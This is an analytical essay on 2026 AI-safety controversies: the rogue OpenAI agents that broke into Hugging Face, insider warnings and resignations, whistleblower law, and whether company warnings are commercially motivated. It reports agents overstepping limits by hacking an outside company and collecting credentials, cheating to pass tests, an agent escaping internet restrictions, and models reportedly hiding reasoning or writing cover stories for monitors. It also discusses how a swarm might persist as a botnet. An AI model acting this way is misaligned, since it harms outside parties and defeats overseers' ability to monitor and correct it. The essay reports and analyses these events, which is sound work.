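The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes a more optimistic version of the argument. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped in 1988 and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to a national team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. The essay argues that complex systems inevitably have accidents, and that accidents that do little damage and that investigators can understand are a chance to prepare. But building the institutions after 1988 took more than 15 years, and according to the essay, there is probably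 not that much time now.

The other reading is that the agents' goals had diverged from their instructions, and that better containment would only hide this. The agents knew which method they had to use but looked for ways around the rule. Many recognised that they were attacking an outside company. Some abandoned their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials for the group.

Nothing in the investigations suggests that the agents aimed to harm Hugging Face. An employee there told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' main goal was to pass a test, but they broke into the company to do it, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised servers. An agent that will do this can be dangerous even if its only goal is to pass a test.

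Both readings of what happened can be true. Better security would have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do, and better-aligned agents would have left Hugging Face alone even if they could reach it. Anthropic's cases show this on a small scale, since all three models had an open connection and only one stopped on its own. The readings have different implications for the future. If carelessness was the main problem, companies can fix it with methods they already know, but if the main problem was misaligned goals, security has to keep improving as fast as the models do.

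### The same misalignment with greater capability

Amodei's argument starts from the second reading. In his September 2026 essay, he worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, between March and September 2027. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

He assumes that alignment will not improve much in the meantime. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced cheating suggests that misalignment can grow along with ability, and Anthropic says that such cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance. But the one Claude model that stopped was the newest, though Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases. OpenAI has also begun rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and his argument does not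 account for any improvement this brings.

AI agents will almost certainly become more capable. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they will be able to complete tasks about 3 times as long after 6 months and 10 times as long after 12. But nobody has shown where "taking over the internet" falls on this scale, or whether the scale applies to it at all. The Morris worm spread widely without intelligence, so a large outbreak might not need a superhuman attacker. Administrators did defeat it, though, and the botnet Amodei describes would have to persist against modern defenders who have AI of their own.

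The swarm would also have to survive its owner's attempts to stop it. In July the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack on Hugging Face faded. A botnet of ordinary computers could keep spreading simple malware, but it probably couldn't run a frontier model. Other agents later gained administrator access inside OpenAI, however, and a more capable swarm might use such access to keep itself running.

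Finally, the agents would need a reason to take over so much. Amodei described the July swarm as essentially a "fanatically devoted collective", which overstates its unity. Agents ignored each other's requests to pause, interfered with each other's work and sometimes refused to take part. One of the main coordinators seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face after finding no connection between it and the test. A swarm with the same misalignment might therefore drop a target that didn't help it, but it might also keep looking for new ones for as long as its task remained impossible.

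Amodei's claim that agents that behaved like this with much greater ability could do enormous damage is well supported. His date is much less certain, because it holds only if alignment, monitoring and outside defences all improve too little within a year, and the companies have changed all three since July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's formal estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. That estimate is consistent with Amodei's warning because it covered the period to 15 July, and he was writing about 2027.

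Swarms of AI agents could also be dangerous when the agents do exactly what they are told. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by August, was more troubled by the prospect of people deploying swarms on purpose. Such people would give the agents better tools and instructions than the July swarm had.

### How often this happens in ordinary use

The incidents of 2026 can't show how well existing safeguards work, because most came from tests that told agents to hack something, with protections reduced on purpose. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. That is a big reduction, but the remaining failure rate depends on the rate without those protections. If one run in 50 went wrong without them, a 100-fold reduction would make it one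 in 5,000, which is still 200 failures in a million runs.

The available counts differ too much to combine. Anthropic found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs it reviewed, while the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in one of every 12. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. The 700 agents at Hugging Face can't be used to calculate a rate either, because they copied and encouraged one another, which makes them statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

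The behaviour has also occurred outside hacking tests. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, and tried to break into the shared service to get them. People give office software impossible tasks every day, usually by accident, but the agents they use have more protections than this one did.

A better estimate would need transcripts from ordinary use as well as from tests, and a way to tell which training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR has called for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to its causes and check whether a company's fixes address those causes. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

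## Warnings from people inside AI companies

The public learned of the July attack because OpenAI's agents broke into another company. If the agents had only taken over OpenAI's own research cluster, outsiders would not have known until OpenAI or one of its employees chose to tell them. The Tribune's *Another AI Researcher quits, claims companies racing to build machines* (2026) quotes a post in which Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, made a similar point. He didn't think the public should have to depend on voluntary disclosure about a technology that might cause extinction.

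An insider warning is a public statement about risk by a current or former employee of a frontier developer. Whistleblowing in the legal sense is narrower, since a whistleblower reports a violation or a specific danger, usually to an authority, and usually reveals something secret. The best-known insider warnings of 2026 revealed few secrets, which affects how strong they are as evidence and how far the law protects the people who gave them.

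### What insiders know

Employees work with models months before the public does, and with some that their company never releases. They also hear what colleagues say in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but privately express fear, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

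Insiders have less of an advantage over outsiders when they make predictions than when they report what they have seen. A researcher who has watched a model deceive its testers knows something that outsiders don't. But whether AI will kill everyone within ten years also depends on future discoveries, rival companies and governments, and working at Anthropic doesn't give anyone special knowledge of those.

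Insiders can also be biased. Employees who own shares may keep quiet about dangers to protect the share price or, as critics of the companies suspect, exaggerate them to make the product sound powerful. Loyal employees tend to be gentle about their own employer and harsh about its rivals, while those with a grievance tend to do the opposite.

Selection bias is harder to correct for. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one, so it probably attracted people who already worried about AI. If they are still worried after three years, that is weak evidence about what they saw there. Employees' surprise is better evidence. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement.

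### The letter of 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

They had reason to be careful. In May, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author of *AI 2027*, had refused to sign. OpenAI withdrew the terms once they became public.

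The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments.

- They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding pay they had earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

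The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial.

### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, addressed the American government instead of AI companies. It argued that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

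The signatories asked for tools, so someone could sign while opposing any slowdown now. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from launch day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later passed 1,300.

The differences are larger relative to each company's size. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask's calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn. The DeepMind percentage is also inexact because the Google signatories included people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed. Some may have disagreed and others may not have seen the statement in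 time, so the signatures can't show what a typical employee thinks.

Support was much stronger among senior leaders. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Seventy people had left public comments by launch day, and they disagreed about a great deal.

David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the pace was dangerous yet. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose" in slowing down collectively. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good without proper care. Sawyer signed because he would rather have a plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

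They also disagreed about what governments should do. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding oversight immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he is deeply wary of how any government might use this technology. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance, and Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China.

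Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Lauren Deason, also of Meta, supported the effort but wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier means.

A few comments contained first-hand evidence. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the models did more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. Two months later, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which was consistent with his account.

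OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day. Anthropic said it supported the statement and cited its own June research. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. According to thezvi, xAI was the only company conspicuously missing from the signatories' employers.

He also complained that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. He strongly supports the statement, but its text supports his complaint. Some signatories, including Clyde and Bennett, did want a slowdown, but the opponents mistakenly treated that as the request all the signatories had made.

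### The resignations of September

Four researchers explained in public within a week why they had left a frontier developer.

| Researcher | Former employer | Left | Public explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 8 September | 8 September | Leaving the industry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Late August | 11 September | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Late August | 12 September | METR |
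| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Not stated | 14 September | BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety |

Benton and Engels had already left when Coxon resigned, although the four posts made it look as if people were leaving because he had. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more about his own, so the posts that week at least partly reflected a spreading willingness to speak.

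**Coxon**, who is 27, had done pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports his explanation of why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

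Coxon's warning went further than his evidence. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. He also said that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested at six months, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This rules out that motive only for Anthropic, since he may have earned shares at OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

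Benton, who managed a team at Anthropic that worked on overseeing AI systems, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier developer spend too little on safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, which he attributes partly to luck. He thinks merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win.

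**Engels** saw a "terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years" but gave no probability. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). **Chughtai** wrote that AI could kill everyone and that alignment research was not on track to be ready in time, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. He was still optimistic that companies could avoid this if they coordinated.

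None of the four went to another frontier developer. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and moved to Anthropic. Two years later, people were leaving Anthropic too. METR and BlueDot Impact both benefit from public concern about AI, which brings them work and support, but Engels probably gave up a good deal of money to join METR.

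Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of the extinction risk in his reply to Coxon. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

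Reporters sometimes confused who had said what. The Indian Express attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. The Tribune called Coxon an executive, while Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, called him a rank-and-file developer. Fortune reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Mint counted more than 125 million views. One person can account for several views, so the audience was probably smaller than either figure, though still very large for a resignation.

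### Staff who doubt that new models can be safe to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Others thought the problem was fixable, so the article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", overstates the reporting.

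Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some of them worked outside the two companies, so the total doesn't show how many employees were worried.

The article describes two technical problems. The first is that training can reward cheating, and models cheat more skilfully as they improve. The second is that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning. According to the sources, some models have hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

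The claim about cover stories would be important if true, because OpenAI's improved monitoring depends on reading the models' chain of thought, and the METR and Redwood investigators had found that the agents in the July attack did not seem to disguise theirs. But the sources' account includes no transcripts or failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether models used cover stories in a handful of tests or in most of them.

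One option under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had warned in his comment on the July statement that if rules apply only to public models, the most advanced capabilities may move into private systems that independent experts can't examine.

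The Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, and the OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. In the replies Mills quotes, neither disputed the sources' description of the models.

International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* collected the political reaction. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. In premarket trading on the day the article came out, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time. Nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, but a report that a company may be unable to sell its best product could lower its share price, so employees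 with shares had a financial reason not to talk to Axios.

### Why 2026 was different from 2024

In 2024 OpenAI answered its critics politely. In 2026 two frontier developers endorsed their employees' statement almost at once.

Much of this difference comes from what the employees asked for. The 2024 letter asked companies to give up power over their own staff, which would have been an immediate loss. The 2026 statement asked a government to help develop tools that might one day restrain every developer equally, and a company can support that without giving up much. The endorsements are therefore poor evidence that companies have become more tolerant of criticism.

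Employers' approval probably increased the number of signatures, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI endorsed the statement and its chief scientist signed it, yet the share of its staff who signed was only a third of Anthropic's. The kind of people who choose to work at Anthropic probably accounts for part of the gap.

Senior signatories make it safer for junior colleagues to use their own names. About 76% of launch-day signatories used their own names in 2026, compared with seven of 13 in 2024. It is hard to separate the effect of senior colleagues signing from that of the employer's approval, because at Anthropic the most senior signatory was also the employer.

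Large numbers clearly aren't necessary for attention. Coxon was one junior researcher, and his posts travelled further than most open letters do.

Visible incidents may explain why people listened to Coxon. In 2024 someone who warned about AI escaping control had to describe a hypothetical future, but by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American developers more feasible. The attack explains the insiders' own concern less well, since the July statement doesn't mention it, although OpenAI had admitted its role a week earlier. Andrew Curran, a commentator who knows people at the companies, told his readers that attitudes there had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent and performed better in internal tests. This is only his impression, but it fits with Anthropic's call in June for the option of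 a pause.

The incidents probably changed the audience more than they changed the people giving the warnings.

### What the law protects

Most of these insiders published opinions, and so far their employers seem to have tolerated that. Eleven weeks after Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, Mills still described him as the company's alignment lead. An employee who published a failed safety test or an internal message might fare worse, because doing so could break a confidentiality agreement.

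California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some disclosures of this kind. Frontier developers may not retaliate against certain employees, or silence them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

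The protection has several gaps.

- **Who can report.** The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Benton would probably have qualified. Coxon probably would not, although pretraining researchers are among the first to see a new model. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff too, but mainly when they report suspected law-breaking.
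- **Whom they can tell.** The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It does not list newspapers or social media, so the employees who spoke to Axios had good reason to stay anonymous.
- **What counts.** OpenAI staff saw agents leaving one another notes in May. To rely on the catastrophic-risk provision, one of them would have needed reasonable cause to connect those notes with a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage.
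- **Where they work.** Chughtai was based in London, where a Californian employment law is unlikely to help.

A federal bill would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. It would cover employees and contractors across the United States, whatever their role. It would also protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when the company had broken no law, which addresses the main complaint of the 2024 letter. Workers who suffered retaliation could go to the Department of Labor and later to court, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not to the press. The 2024 signatories had wanted protection for going public as a last resort.

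Even a perfect whistleblower law would depend on somebody noticing a danger and taking a personal risk to report it. Benton wants companies to routinely report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards. If such rules had treated the agents' notes in May as a near-miss, outsiders could have learned of them two months before the attack without anyone at OpenAI risking their career.

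## Whether the companies' warnings serve the companies

Employees who own shares can gain or lose from what they say about risk, and their employers stand to gain or lose much more. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, in the same half-year that its leaders published three long warnings about the technology it sells. Critics accuse AI companies of using such warnings to advertise their products' power, to obtain rules that only large firms can meet, or to divert attention from harms AI already causes. Critics often make these accusations together, but each relies on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

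### Hype

The hype argument has four steps.

1. Saying that a product could be dangerous also says that it is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power.
3. A company therefore gains from the warning whether or not the danger is real.
4. So the warning is poor evidence of danger.

The fullest version of this argument is in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its business events. *When AI builds itself* appeared three days after the company filed confidentially for a share listing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 10 days after Amodei's September essay, and his November essay came 11 days after the listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out the timing of the June warning. The blogger admits having no proof that anyone planned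 these dates.

The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had so many events in this period. Between June and November, the company released new models in June, July, September and November, filed for its listing twice and then listed. By a rough count, three in four days in those six months fell within 11 days of one of these events. If Anthropic had published three warnings on random days, there would have been about a 40% chance that all three fell that close to an event.

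Frightening people is also an odd way to sell a product. According to an article in The Information, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated into Chinese, an Anthropic director suggested a campaign about the benefits of AI, such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot because he thought the stakes were existential. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. The director evidently didn't think fear was good for business. But buyers may react differently from the general public, and a bank's head of security might well want a model whose maker calls it dangerous.

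Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests another commercial motive. He doubts that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch. If all developers slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. A company with this motive would want an actual slowdown, not just the publicity from talking about one.

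### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules end up benefiting the firms they are supposed to restrain. Critics of the AI companies argue as follows.

1. Testing, audits and waiting periods cost a large and a small developer roughly the same amount.
2. The large developer can afford them and the small one may not be able to.
3. Large developers are asking for these rules and helping to write them.
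4. The rules would therefore protect large developers from competition.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this charge on the day of Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep out new competitors. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. This objection would hold even if Anthropic's motives were good, since somebody else could capture a powerful regulator later.

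One reply is that the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News explains, so a video start-up would probably not have to follow them. Tech Trenches answers that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. This is true, but anyone training a frontier model already needs a huge budget, and the salaries of a few evaluators would be a small part of it. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would be a greater burden. It would also hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited.

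The specific rules Anthropic asks for are better evidence of whether it seeks regulatory capture than the fact that it asks for regulation. A company seeking capture would want one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Amodei's November essay opposes both such an override and the protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz criticises much of the essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but strongly agrees with Amodei on these two points.

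However, Anthropic had recently been promoting a draft bill in Congress that, according to Tech Trenches, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Politico revealed the draft in October. Yet in June the company had said, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have displaced so much state law. Two days after Politico's report, one of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the part that overrode state law.

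Anthropic may have weakened its demands so that a bill could pass, which is normal in lobbying. But the draft is the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture, because Anthropic wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it.

### Distraction from present harms

The distraction argument is that lawmakers and journalists have limited time, so the more they spend on extinction, the less they have for harms that AI is doing now. That benefits the companies responsible for those harms. TVW summarised the case of sceptics who make this argument, and Olson made a similar complaint about the language people used for the Hugging Face attack.

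The distraction argument rests on a weak assumption, that attention to future harms reduces attention to present ones. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm and also a warning about worse ones, so it could have drawn attention to both. Rules for both can also coexist. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would leave states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection. The distraction argument is plausible but unproven, and it could be tested by checking whether bills on present harms stall when warnings about extinction are most prominent.

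The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a related complaint from Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic that the industry's leading figures describe progress as unstoppable and loss of control as inevitable, as if the public had no choice. This only partly fits Amodei, who rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and says the risk depends on what developers and societies do. But he also calls a pause infeasible, which rules out one of the choices Warzel wants people to have.

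### The open-weight letter and its signatories

Opponents of restraint have commercial interests too. On 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' statement on pacing, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it and that 235 companies and organisations signed, including Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation and the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI signed later.

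The letter argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. It said concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models makes this worse by creating "a small number of single points of failure" and weakening competition. Open-weight models, it argued, let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. The letter also defended distillation, the training of one model on the output of another.

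Anthropic answered three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But it said that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build better models than the United States. It also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Each side's position suits its business. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so both can earn money from open-weight models that others trained. Y Combinator's start-ups, such as Argil, benefit from cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Open-weight models compete with these, and distillation helps rivals copy them. 凤凰网 reports that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have criticised Amodei, directly or indirectly, for having too much power, being too gloomy or exaggerating the dangers of open models.

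The letter's arguments still deserve an answer. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to investigate with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help, which supports the letter's claim that relying on a few closed models is risky. But the outside scrutiny the letter argues for would not let anyone recall a dangerous model once other people have copies.

Governments have interests too. TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry describing the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Chinese developers were behind at the time, and Amodei's plan included keeping export controls on them.

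### When a warning costs something

Nearly everyone in the debate has something to gain, so it helps to look at what they give up by taking their positions. A costly signal is an action that a sincere person is more likely to take than an insincere one, because the insincere person would lose too much by taking it. A warning that costs a company nothing is therefore weak evidence of its sincerity, and a warning that costs it revenue is stronger evidence.

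In this example, a company is sincere if it believes its own warning. Suppose a sincere company would delay a model with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. An observer who sees a delay should then multiply the odds that the company is sincere by 0.6/0.2, or 3. The table compares a delay with two other observations. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Odds of sincerity multiply by |
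|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Delays a model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Does not delay the model | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Someone who began with even odds that the company is sincere should be 75% confident of it after seeing the delay. A sceptic who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. The sceptic can therefore take the delay seriously and still think the company is probably insincere.

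How much a delay indicates sincerity depends on why an insincere company might delay. If a lawsuit or a public scandal raised an insincere company's probability of delaying from 0.2 to 0.5, the same delay would multiply the odds that the company is sincere by only 1.2. Two delays would multiply the odds by 9 only if they were independent, which two delays after the same scandal are not.

Companies can usually make conditional promises without giving up much. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to honor its June offer to join a pause by all the leading developers, because at least one rival would always refuse. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That view is reasonable, but OpenAI could hold it without giving up anything.

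### The promises to stop

In an August 2026 letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Bernie Sanders quoted promises that all had conditions. He told the three men that the conditions had been met and demanded that they stop, according to thezvi.

- **Anthropic** promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.
- **OpenAI** promised in 2025 to "halt further development" if a model reached a critical level of capability, until strong safeguards were in place.
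- **Meta** promised in 2025 to stop development if it judged that a model had reached its critical risk threshold and it could not reduce the risk.

Anthropic had dropped its promise six months before Sanders quoted it. On 24 February 2026, it revised its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Withdrawing a promise openly is more honest than quietly breaking it, but a company gives up little by making a promise it can cancel before the condition is met.

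On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It formally classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI arguably kept its promise, since it stopped some work and then added safeguards. But it decided for itself when the safeguards were strong enough, and did so in less than a month.

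Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Delaying a launch is not stopping development, but Meta's promise applies only if Meta decides its own threshold has been crossed.

Amodei has since made a similar promise, to stop if Anthropic ever believes it can't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

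### What the companies held back and what they released

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some work in 2026 and went on releasing new models.

| 2026 | Held back | Released |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic limits its Mythos-class models to a small group of cyber defenders | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks; Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | |
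| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model and holds back some newer models | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

The August and September pauses came after serious incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI was the first leading developer to reveal such a pause and Anthropic the second. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. It released Fable 5.1 a day after announcing the pause.

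OpenAI's September pause was broader and came after an agent escaped its internet restrictions during training. The same month, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Shelving a finished model so close to its release must have been expensive.

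Even so, these decisions are only modest evidence that the companies are sincere. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and customers don't want a product that exceeds its instructions. An insincere company would probably have done the same to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. The pauses are better evidence that the companies can stop quickly when they have to, which people sometimes doubt.

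Anthropic delayed its Mythos-class models before the scandals. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In October, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote that by delaying the models the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals used the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

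His list is a company's own selection of its best moments. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. He was disappointed with the results of the September promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in, but neither gave them full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

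### The six-week delay

Anthropic's latest delay stands out because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

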